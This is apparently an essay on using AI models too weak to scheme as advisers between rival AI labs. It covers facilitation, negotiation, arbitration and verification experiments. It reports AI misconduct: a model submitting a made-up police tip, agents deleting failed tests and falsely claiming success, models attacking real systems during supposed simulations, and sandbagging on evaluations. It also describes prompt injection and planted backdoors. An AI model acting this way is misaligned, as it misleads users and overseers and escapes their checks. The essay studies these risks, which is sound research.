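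Defenders of inability arguments can reply that sandbagging well is itself an advanced ability. The model has to realise it is being tested, work out which results would worry the testers, and do badly on those while behaving normally elsewhere. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes one experiment in which models with better reasoning and instruction-following were more prone to sandbag when told to. Small models sandbag clumsily. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, which leaves a pattern testers can look for.

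Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* that even strong models have trouble controlling how badly they do. When they told Claude Opus 5 to score 60 percent of its usual result on a multiple-choice test, it still answered 98 percent of the questions correctly. When they told it to aim for 40 percent of its usual result, it answered only 22 percent correctly instead of about 39 percent.

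This supports the reply less than it seems to, because a schemer taking DeepMind's stealth tests would only have to fail, not hit a precise score. The same experiment shows that failing is easy, since Claude Opus 5 got about 1 percent right when told to aim for 20 percent of its usual result. The difficult parts are deciding to fail without being told to, and failing only where it matters. Gan and colleagues also lowered a model's score to within about 2 percentage points of a target by training it. Lab B might therefore worry more about Lab A deliberately making the adviser look weak than about the adviser doing so itself.

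The reply also becomes circular when testers are measuring the abilities that sandbagging requires, such as situational awareness. Balesni and colleagues note that testers can't assume a model is unable to sandbag on these tests. If a model fails a test of situational awareness, testers can't rule out sandbagging by saying the model lacks the awareness to sandbag, because that is what the test was meant to establish.

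Breaking the circle requires some independent evidence. One source is the training on correct examples that worked for Taylor and colleagues. Balesni and colleagues suggest another, which is to test a series of similar models at regular steps in capability. If scores rise smoothly from the weakest to the strongest, a model in the middle could be hiding its ability only by scoring close to what its place in the series predicts. Hitting a target score is difficult, and here that difficulty does support the reply. A sudden drop or plateau in the scores would be a warning sign.

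This method assumes that the relevant abilities grow predictably, but some may appear abruptly. It works best for a model much weaker than the strongest available, because testers can compare it with both weaker and stronger related models. The most capable model has no stronger related model to compare it with, and it is also the most likely to be able to sandbag.

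## How well do models of modest ability help people reach agreement?

Forethought's April 2026 article lists six coordination tools roughly in order of difficulty. Five of them could matter to rivals like Lab A and Lab B: facilitating group decisions, negotiating, arbitrating disputes, overseeing institutions, and verifying agreements confidentially. The sixth introduces people who would gain from knowing each other, and the two labs already know each other. Researchers have tried the easier tools on volunteers, and arbitrators have started using one in real disputes.

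The weak-adviser proposal needs models that can do these jobs but are too weak to scheme, so it matters which model each experiment used. DeepMind tested seven models for its inability argument, including two that come up repeatedly in these experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025).

### Facilitation

Forethought envisions a facilitator that reads the background to a decision and then talks briefly and privately with each participant, whether there are 3 or 300. It maps the main considerations and disagreements, identifies who might know something that would change the discussion, and sends everyone a summary. Then it proposes a statement or a next step and revises it as people object. Forethought considers this fairly feasible with present technology. It is less sure that current models can map a discussion accurately in real time, but expects that extra training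 or scaffolding would make this possible.

The best-known evidence comes from the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built it from two copies of Chinchilla, a language model DeepMind introduced in 2022, and trained each copy further for its own task.

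About five people each write a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One copy of the model drafts many possible statements of the group's common ground. A second copy predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank the drafts. The system then runs a simulated election with the predicted rankings as ballots and shows the group the drafts that do best. The members rank these themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements in the same way.

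The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues made one member of each of 75 groups the mediator. These mediators got some training and a bonus for every statement that their group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. Its statements were longer, which made people like them more, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones, but no fairer as summaries and no better at including the minority's view.

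The procedure also brought people's own views closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group of five that splits 3 to 2 scores 20 and one that splits 4 to 1 scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points, as it would if one such group in five moved from 3–2 to 4–1 and the rest didn't change. Agreement didn't change in groups where people only read and rated one another's opinions. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, gave similar results, although no discussion shifted opinion on Brexit.

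It is harder to say how much of this was due to the model. When a group preferred the human mediator's statement, its members' views converged about as much. That suggests the procedure caused much of the convergence, and that a competent person could run it for a small group. The machine's main advantage was speed, since it wrote a statement in seconds while a person needed several minutes.

The Chinchilla-based model did better than the larger and newer Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had instructions for the task but no special training. This is very encouraging for the weak-adviser proposal. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay from 2026, attributes the difference mainly to the smaller model's training on people's preferences. Forethought has likewise recommended collecting task-specific data because it can make a tool useful before general AI progress does. But the Habermas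 Machine learned from more than 2,000 members of the public, and there are too few heads of AI labs to recruit that many to rate draft agreements.

#### Decisions with a right answer

Stating common ground is different from making a good decision together. Psychologists study group decisions with hidden-profile tasks, in which each member knows only some of the facts and the group can identify the best choice only by pooling them. Lab A and Lab B are in a similar position if each has private evidence about how dangerous the next generation of models will be.

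In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 281 groups of five choose which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw a single message asking everyone to share what they knew, some had a human facilitator, and some had GPT-4o, which posted a message every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it. Groups with GPT-4o shared more information because their least active members participated more. But neither they nor the groups with a human facilitator chose significantly better than groups without help.

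A later experiment had a better result with a stronger model. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to pick the best of three job candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) followed the conversation and scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member, or arguing for an alternative when people seemed to be agreeing too fast. It intervened only if one scored above 70. It had no information about the candidates, so it could not steer a group towards the right one. All three members chose correctly in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator (33 percent). They did so in 26 of 46 groups (57 percent) when GPT-5 wrote to the whole group, and in the same number when it wrote privately to each member.

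GPT-5's greater ability might explain why it succeeded where GPT-4o failed, but the experiments differed in other ways. GPT-5 chose when to post, while GPT-4o mostly posted on a timer. Alsobay and colleagues also set a harder problem. Each person's facts made the same wrong city look best, so the groups started out agreeing on it. In the later experiment, each person's facts favored a different candidate, which gave the groups a reason to keep talking. So if the managers of both labs share a mistaken belief about the risks, a facilitator that only manages the discussion may not help them notice it.

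Córdova and colleagues' scoring may also overstate how much GPT-5 helped. They counted a group as successful only if its vote was both unanimous and correct, and groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may therefore come from persuading a lone dissenter in groups where most members already had the right answer. That would still be useful to two labs that need a joint decision, but it is a smaller achievement than improving a group's judgement.

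#### Decisions about what people want

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, studied a problem closer to bargaining, where people have different preferences and there is no correct answer. Groups of three discussed for five minutes how to divide real donations, $7,200 in total, between charities. Groups whose members' final choices were closer together had more influence on the actual payments.

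In the larger of two studies, with 675 people, Gemini 2.5 Flash did not significantly increase agreement compared with no facilitator, whether it mainly summarised or watched for specific problems such as people drifting off topic. The study had a good chance of detecting even a fairly small effect, so this null result deserves some weight. A smaller study compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, two other lightweight models from 2025, and no model stood out on agreement.

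People nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, mostly because they felt it included everyone, but the transcripts showed that participation was no more equal than before. The facilitators also shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. In a negotiation, a shift like that could matter much more to the parties than whether they enjoyed the meeting, and they might not notice it.

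People may decline to take part in AI-facilitated deliberation even if those who have tried it are satisfied. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes research in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, and those already sceptical of AI were especially reluctant. However well a facilitator performs, it can't help two labs reach agreement if one of them refuses to use it.

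#### Larger groups

Two labs trying to reach agreement may need only a good human mediator. Models have a clearer advantage with dozens of governments or thousands of citizens, because no person can read and combine so many opinions quickly. Participants still have to read drafts and reply. *Habermolt* (2026) avoids this by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which saves participants time but leaves more of the judgement to the model.

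*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests a way to keep people involved. A thousand residents could split into 100 tables of ten. The system would look for common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. Residents could check the statement at every level for views that the model made up, which is hard to do with a single summary of 1,000 opinions. This would suit a weak model because each step is about as hard as the small-group task that Chinchilla could already do.

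Nobody has yet shown that it works at that scale. In all these experiments, participants also had little to gain by hiding what they knew or wanted. The bonus for choosing the right job candidate, for example, went to everyone or to no one. Lab A's managers, by contrast, might lose a great deal by telling a facilitator how long a pause they could accept.

### Negotiation

In Forethought's version of automated negotiation, each party has its own AI delegate. The delegate reads the relevant documents, asks its principal (the person or organisation it represents) about anything important that is still unclear, and chooses a strategy. The delegates communicate through a neutral mediating system. This system receives private information from each side without passing it on, and looks for deals that everyone would like. The delegates then bring their principals a proposal and an explanation of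 what it would take to get more.

Forethought says delegates can't yet be made secure enough for high-stakes use. No one knows how to make a delegate reliably serve its principal's real interests rather than tell them what they want to hear. But Forethought thinks people can already experiment where little is at stake, for example by letting delegates settle the temperature of an office.

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested several ways of using a model in a bargaining game. Three players trade coloured chips that are worth different amounts to each of them, and nobody knows the others' values. The researchers scored each group by the value its trades created, as a share of the most that trading could have created. Groups of people in an earlier experiment averaged 0.537. When copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash played all three roles, with instructions designed for the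 game, they scored 0.595.

The researchers then gave 243 people access to the model in three different roles, one per game. As an adviser it suggested a move, as a coach it commented on the player's planned move, and as a delegate it moved without asking.

| Role of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Change in group score compared with unaided people | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.006 | 44% |
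| Coach | +0.026 | 15% |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 19% |

The remaining 21 percent of players preferred no AI. The changes for the adviser and the coach are too small to distinguish from chance. The delegate's gain looks better, but it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. So people did about as well without AI advice as with it, even though the adviser was better at the game than they were.

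The adviser failed to help because players often changed or ignored its suggestions and went back to cautious trades, such as one chip for one chip. Among the trades that players accepted in adviser games, those made with AI help created about 20 percent more value than those made without it. The conditions made the advice hard to use. Players had 60 seconds for each turn and spent about 10 of them waiting for the model, and the researchers chose not to tell players that the model outperformed people. A minister with a month to think and evidence of the adviser's record might follow its advice more often.

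This is still a difficulty for the weak-adviser proposal. Keeping a person in charge is a natural safeguard against a model that might be misaligned, but in this game the safeguard removed nearly all of the benefit. A more capable model might not have fixed this, because Gemini 2.5 Pro did only slightly better than Flash in simulated games, and people could have ignored its advice just as easily.

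A language model may not be the best tool for some negotiations. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, GPT-4o agents, and purpose-built statistical programs that use probability theory to update their estimates as the game goes on. The statistical programs gained the most. The GPT-4o agents could match people, but they tended to make concessions to get their offers accepted, which a tougher opponent could exploit. A statistical program can't scheme, so it is an even safer choice than a weak language model. But it only works where somebody has reduced the negotiation to numbers. Lab A and Lab B might use one to divide a fixed amount of computing power, but they couldn't use it to decide what counts as safety research.

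#### When one side has a better model

A lab that uses only a weak adviser also has to consider what its rival is using. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude models bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. Each employee had $100 to spend and spoke to Claude for less than ten minutes beforehand, and nobody could intervene once trading began. In the version that counted, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. The agents agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an employee bought a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

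In two parallel versions of the market, half the employees on average got Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. The same broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

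People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its prices, so instructions didn't make up for a weaker model.

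Anthropic ran no market in which employees bargained for themselves, so the experiment can't show that either model was better than no agent. Haiku did complete ordinary deals, but it was at a disadvantage against Opus. If that disadvantage holds in larger negotiations, Lab A's caution would get it a worse deal whenever Lab B used a stronger model. The labs could agree to use the same weak model, but each could then gain by secretly breaking that agreement, which is the problem they already have with the slowdown. A single shared mediator would help somewhat, although either lab could still privately ask a stronger model how to answer it.

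People also need a way to judge a delegate other than by their own satisfaction. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) proposes one for bargaining between companies and their suppliers. The method compares the agent's results with those that game theory predicts for fully rational bargainers with the same private information. This requires a game that someone has solved, and nobody has solved one for a treaty on AI.

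### Arbitration

An arbitrator decides a dispute that the parties can't settle themselves. Forethought imagines companies writing AI arbitration into their contracts. The system would first confirm with both parties what the contract means. If a dispute later arose, it would collect their documents and messages, consider the case from different viewpoints, and publish a decision with its reasons. It might then release money that the parties had set aside. Either side could pay for a fuller review and eventually go to court.

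Forethought thinks language models can already do basic versions of most of these steps. Besides the problem of neutrality, a model's judgement may not be good enough for important cases, and the model can't reliably tell which of two conflicting accounts of real events is true.

A limited form of AI arbitration is already in use. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) and its international branch opened their AI arbitrator to the construction industry in November 2025 (AAA-ICDR, 2025). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the association trained the tool on more than 1,500 past construction awards and was the first major arbitration body to use AI to generate awards. Parties have to opt in. The tool identifies the issues in their submissions, summarises the case and drafts an award (Gorer, 2026, *AI Arbitration*). The parties check that it has represented their arguments correctly.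 According to the AAA, a human arbitrator then reviews the reasoning, makes any necessary changes and signs the award.

The association accepts only two-party disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, and Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* notes that this excludes hearings and complicated facts. The association expects to save at least 20 to 25 percent of the time and 35 percent of the cost in suitable cases. These forecasts of efficiency don't show whether the awards are as fair as those that arbitrators write alone. Because the tool is specialised, it also doesn't show how capable a general-purpose model would have to be to do the same work.

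Human review may be a legal requirement as well as a precaution. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI. It also raises the question of how anyone would detect excessive reliance in an award with no obvious mistakes.

A dispute over an AI slowdown would be harder in almost every respect. Builders who disagree about an unpaid invoice have a contract, a body of similar past cases, and courts that will enforce the result. Two states arguing over whether a training run broke their treaty would have few if any precedents, and probably conflicting technical evidence. A weak model could still help by setting out each side's case and showing where they conflict, since both sides can correct it, but the ruling would have to come from people whom both states accept.

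### Oversight of institutions

In the ordinary version of this tool, a model checks an institution's public claims against its internal records, and people review what it flags. In Forethought's more ambitious version, institutions would continually deposit their records in a secure system that no person could read in full. Models would compare the records with press releases, budgets and official filings as they arrived, and might publish their findings immediately. At Lab A, such a system could compare what the company tells the public about its safety testing with what its staff did.

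Forethought rates present models as fairly reliable at the basic comparison, but is less confident that they could search very large collections without too many false alarms. Suppose that 100,000 records contain 50 serious discrepancies, and that a model finds 45 of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other records. It will flag about 1,045 records, and only about 4 percent of those flags will be correct. This would still greatly reduce an inspector's work, from reading 100,000 records to reading about 1,000. But a system that published every alarm automatically would make roughly 1,000 false accusations, which is why Forethought warns about defamation. It suggests letting institutions answer a finding with further evidence.

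The ordinary version needs only a moderately good model and a person with time to check its work. Access to records is the larger obstacle. Existing oversight bodies could use the tool on records they already have, and Forethought proposes a trial with an American inspector general, an official who investigates a government agency from within. Requiring AI companies to hand over new records would probably take legislation, which the companies might resist. These claims about what models can do are Forethought's estimates, and they have not yet been tested in a controlled trial, as facilitation has.

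### Confidential verification

If Lab A and Lab B are in a prisoner's dilemma, the help they need most is verification. In Forethought's sketch, the two labs jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor goes through all of Lab A's data and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It then reports its conclusions to both labs, along with how confident it is that it saw everything and that nobody tried to mislead it. Finally, it deletes its copy of the data.

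Forethought, which places this among the harder tools, suggests starting with financial audits, legal audits and checks on where products come from. How reliable the auditor must be for a slowdown depends partly on the penalty for cheating. In the invented prisoner's dilemma from earlier, a lab that slows down alongside its rival gets 4, and one that races while its rival holds back gets 5. Let q be the chance that the auditor catches a cheat, f the chance that it wrongly accuses an honest lab, and F the penalty. Honesty then pays better if

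4 − fF > 5 − qF, which means (q − f)F > 1.

With a penalty of 2, the auditor's chance of catching a cheat has to exceed its chance of accusing an honest lab by more than 50 percentage points. A penalty of 10 reduces this to 10 points, so even a mediocre auditor could deter cheating. But the larger penalty also makes false accusations much more harmful to honest labs. If the auditor wrongly accuses honest labs 20 percent of the time, an honest lab's expected payoff is 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 2, the same as when both labs race, so it has no reason to sign. In this simple model, a verification system can still work if it misses a fair number of violations, as long as it rarely accuses honest labs.

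These numbers apply only if the auditor sees genuine data. A lab that wanted to cheat could give it a complete and consistent set of false records. The auditor also has to know that nothing is missing before it can conclude that no secret training run took place. Forethought suggests building a prototype that tries to tell real surroundings from fake ones. That would make the auditor more useful, but it is also a form of situational awareness, one of the two abilities that DeepMind's argument requires the model to lack. For this task, making a model harder for people to fool may directly weaken the reason for trusting it.

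Narrower checks could avoid some of the difficulty. If inspectors collect the records themselves, for example from electricity meters or chip deliveries, a weak model could compare those records with a lab's declarations, and people could investigate any differences.

### Words, process and strategy

The results are best where the model worked on wording or on the course of a discussion. Chinchilla put into words what a group already thought, and GPT-5 reminded people to share what they already knew. In both cases people supplied the substance and could judge the help themselves. A lab manager can likewise tell whether a draft expresses the lab's position without trusting the model's assessment of that position.

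There is much less evidence about strategic advice. The trials used games with fixed rules and known payoffs, where researchers can calculate how well a player did. An adviser to Lab A would have to judge whether Lab B was sincere, whether an exception for safety research would become a loophole, and what would happen to Lab A if the talks failed. Even in the chip game, where the model's judgement was demonstrably better than the players', its advice brought no measurable gain because the players didn't follow it.

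If the labs only need reassurance, a published statement that both endorse might be enough, and a model from 2022 could help write it. But the Habermas Machine's users did not have to act on the statements they agreed on, and acting on a statement is harder than agreeing with it. If the labs need verification, there is much less evidence that weak models can help.

| Task | Weakest model shown to help | Stakes tested | Missing for use between rival labs or states |
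|---|---|---|---|
| Wording common ground | Chinchilla (2022), with special training | Opinions on UK policy, with nothing to carry out | Trials with people who have secrets to protect and can commit an organisation |
| Pooling information for a decision | GPT-5 (2025); GPT-4o (2024) increased sharing but did not improve decisions | A small bonus for choosing a fictional job candidate | Trials in which people gain by withholding information |
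| Advising a negotiator | None; Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) gave good advice that players often ignored | Bonuses averaging $4.50 | Advice on open-ended strategy that people can check and will follow |
| Negotiating as a delegate | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), but the gain was only suggestive | The same bonuses | Strong security, and assurance that the other side isn't using a better model |
| Arbitration | No controlled comparison; a specialised tool has been in use since November 2025 | Real two-party construction disputes, decided on documents | Verifiable neutrality, ways to resolve conflicting evidence, and enforcement |
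| Oversight of institutions | No trial; Forethought expects decent reliability from models of 2026 | None | Legal access to records and protection against falsified ones |
| Confidential verification | No trial of an AI auditor | None | Complete and genuine data, few false accusations, and hardware that both sides trust |

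## What can go wrong with an adviser that cannot scheme?

If testers proved that a model was too weak to scheme, Lab A and Lab B could stop worrying that their adviser was working towards a goal of its own. But even without planning anything, the model might get facts wrong, flatter whoever was asking, or favour one side, and somebody might still use it against the labs.

AI developers also treat these as separate problems. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) argues that the company's models of summer 2025 posed no significant risk of sabotage. The argument excludes sycophancy and threats in which people who intend harm play a central role. These exclusions keep the argument manageable, but a negotiator who read only the conclusion could easily mistake it for a general assurance.

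### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the street named on the page. The page contained no description, and the model had seen nobody. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

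Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid using forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, but says it may revise this view.

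The tip did little damage. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), nobody had forwarded it to the police, who found it marked as spam in the website's records. But Anthropic did not discover the tip until September 28, ten weeks after the model sent it.

The model had also done well on Anthropic's test of agentic misalignment, which checks for worse behaviour, such as blackmail. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 gets full marks on it. A model can get a perfect score and still give a false tip, because it can invent a witness statement without malice.

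An adviser could do the same thing in a negotiation. Suppose it has to summarise the positions of twelve governments, one of which never replied. The summary has a space for each government, so the model fills the empty one with a plausible position, and the other eleven respond to a demand that nobody made. Requiring the adviser to quote the passage behind each entry would catch most of these inventions.

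Larger models do this too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also covers cases in which Claude models exploited a software flaw on a server and got round restrictions on data, and larger models were responsible for some of these cases. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents or the number of runs it had reviewed. So nobody outside the company can work out whether Haiku does this more often than larger Claude models.

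### Do weaker models cheat more?

Better figures exist for cheating. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages each one's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. At the other end, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

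Some results suggest that weaker models cheat more, including those for Flash, Google's lighter line of models. Similarly, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, while its successor, Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1 percent. But the seven best models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that a developer's training methods matter a great deal. The estimates are also rough, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5. The contrast between Astra and Flash still holds, but small differences in rank are meaningless.

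The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear relationship between models' capability and their attempts to cheat. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested sometimes tried to cheat on hacking exercises. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI concludes that training, along with raw capability, substantially shapes this behaviour.

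Gray Swan's figures show that being lighter doesn't protect a model from cheating, but not that weakness causes cheating. They also provide little evidence about models as old as GPT-4o or Chinchilla, since the tracker concentrates on frontier releases. Anyone choosing a weak adviser would have to test that particular model. The four open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine, cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 percent of runs. This should worry rivals who want a model both sides can inspect.

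Cheating can look a lot like scheming. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents and found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2 percent. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete. This misled the user, but nothing suggests that the agent wanted anything beyond appearing to finish the job.

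The adviser's motive may not matter much to Lab A. If the adviser claims to have compared all 60 clauses of a draft with the agreed terms but skipped 5, the lab may sign terms it never accepted. Asking the adviser whether it skipped any is not a reliable check, because AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating. A person who rechecked 12 clauses at random would have about a 69 percent chance of finding at least one of the 5 skipped clauses.

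### Wrong facts

Capable models also make plain mistakes. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots before the November midterm elections. In October, 14 percent of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit that ran the test said it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

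Voting rules are hard for a language model because they differ between states and change between elections, and its training text contains the old rules as well as the new ones. Treaty talks pose the same problem. Each round produces a draft that looks almost identical to the last, and a model might quote last month's limit on training runs. This is the easiest failure to deal with because an authoritative text exists, so the parties can give the model the current draft and have it cite the clause. They can't do this for facts that nobody has published, such as how much computing power a rival has.

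### Telling each side what it wants to hear

Training can make models sycophantic without anybody intending it, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. The problem persists in recent models. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from November 2026, scored 17.0 percent on Gray Swan's sycophancy benchmark, where a perfect score is zero.

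Flattery could be enough to break an agreement. In the assurance game, Lab A does better by slowing down only if the chance that Lab B slows down is above 2/3. Suppose Lab A's managers put that chance at 0.7, so they lean towards slowing down. One of them asks the adviser whether they are being naive about Lab B. The adviser notices the doubt and agrees with it, and the managers' estimate falls to 0.6, which makes racing look better. If the same conversation takes place at Lab B, both labs race, although each was ready to slow down before it asked for advice.

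Goldhaber is sceptical partly because advisers might entrench what each person already believes by giving them convincing arguments for it. The parties can test for this by putting the same question to the adviser twice, once from a trusting manager and once from a suspicious one, and checking whether its estimate changes. A mediator that both labs use could also show each lab what it told the other, though the labs would lose some secrecy.

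### Political and commercial bias

An adviser can also favor the same side no matter who asks. McQue reports that chatbots recommended candidates to voters, and Gray Swan's tracker covers ideological bias, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A model may pick up a political bias from its training text or from the people who rate its answers.

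Commercial bias matters more for a slowdown. Some AI systems already play down controversies about the companies that made them, and Goldhaber points out that AI companies have a strong incentive to push subtly against concerns about catastrophic risk. Lab A and Lab B would be asking about those concerns. He also expects many groups to advertise their AI as truthful whether or not it is, which he calls truth-washing. The bias could also go the other way, because people who want a slowdown would have a motive to build an adviser that exaggerates the danger.

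If the model favors AI companies over everybody else, swapping the two labs' names in a question would not reveal it, since both labs would benefit equally and the answer would stay the same. Testers could look for this bias by describing a risk with the same probabilities and evidence in another industry, such as drug development, and checking whether the model recommends more caution there. The two labs have little reason to run this test, so somebody outside the negotiation would probably have to.

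### Advice that makes a crisis worse

An adviser escalates when it keeps recommending harsher responses than the situation requires. A language model might do this because it learns about crises from what people have written, and people probably write more about wars than about disputes that officials settled quietly. A user who asks for the strongest move for one side may also lead the model to treat the crisis as a contest.

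A small bias in advice can have large effects because each side reacts to the other. Suppose two states use advisers that always recommend a response 20 percent stronger than the last provocation. The tenth response would be more than six times as strong as the original act (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). If the advisers recommended responses 10 percent weaker, the tenth would be about a third as strong as the original act (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). An official who read only one recommendation might find it reasonable. Reviewers would have to run whole simulated crises, with the model advising both sides, to see the cumulative effect of its advice.

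Models don't always hold back when an exercise seems to have become real. In 2026 Claude models attacked real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic later edited a transcript to make it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. It did not try to conceal what it had done, so its behaviour was dangerous but not scheming. Hacking exercises are very different from diplomacy, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to attack. But a government that asks its adviser how to win a confrontation is giving it a similar kind of instruction.

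### When a party writes to the adviser

Prompt injection works because a language model receives both its instructions and its documents as text, and can mistake one for the other. Lab B could hide an instruction in its submission and influence the result without Lab A noticing. This can happen even if the model has no hidden aims, because the failure comes from following instructions too readily.

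Gray Swan (2025) and AISI ran a month-long public competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave. About 62,000 attempts, or 3.4 percent, succeeded. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The success rate varies widely between models. In a November 2026 competition on Gray Swan's site, it ranged from 0.3 percent per attempt for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. At those rates, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts would be about 6 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra and 91 percent for Nemotron.

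A party with a copy of the adviser could practise on it far more than 20 times before the talks began. A model that does well on one kind of test may also do badly on another. Faisal notes that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in documents, but cheated more than the OpenAI models. The parties can reduce the danger by limiting submissions to numbers and fixed choices where the task allows, and by having a person read any free text.

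### Behaviour that somebody planted

Whoever trains a model can teach it to behave well in general but differently in certain circumstances. For example, Lab A might train a shared adviser to interpret ambiguous clauses in Lab A's favour whenever a document concerns limits on computing power. Lab A's engineers do the scheming, and the model only has to learn to associate one kind of document with one kind of answer, which language models are good at.

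Ordinary tests are unlikely to find the behaviour if the circumstances that trigger it are rare. If 1 in 100,000 test questions would set it off, a tester who asked 300 questions would have about a 0.3 percent chance of seeing it. Searching for it deliberately is better but still difficult, as the auditing game on sandbagging showed.

Weakness helps a little. A weak model can follow a simple planted rule, but it could hardly improvise a long and subtle campaign on its developer's behalf, so the planted behaviour would have to be fairly crude. The parties can also use a model that was released before anyone proposed the talks. Nobody could have trained it for this negotiation, although its developer might have trained it to favour the developer's interests in general. The best check is probably to put the same question to a model from a different developer, because Lab A can't plant anything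 in a model it never trained.

### Three advisers or one

That check works only if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose three parties each ask an adviser a yes-or-no question, such as whether a draft permits a certain training run, and each adviser is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in 0.1 percent of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all use one model that gives everyone the same answer, all three are wrong together in 10 percent of cases.

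Advisers from different companies probably fall between these extremes, because the companies train their models on much of the same text. For example, the advisers might all get the same 5 percent of questions wrong and make independent errors on the rest, bringing each one's total error rate to 10 percent.

| | All three wrong | Advisers disagree | Chance that a unanimous answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
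| Independent errors | 0.1% | 27% | 0.1% |
| Half of each adviser's errors shared | 5.0% | 14% | 5.8% |
| One shared model | 10% | 0% | 10% |

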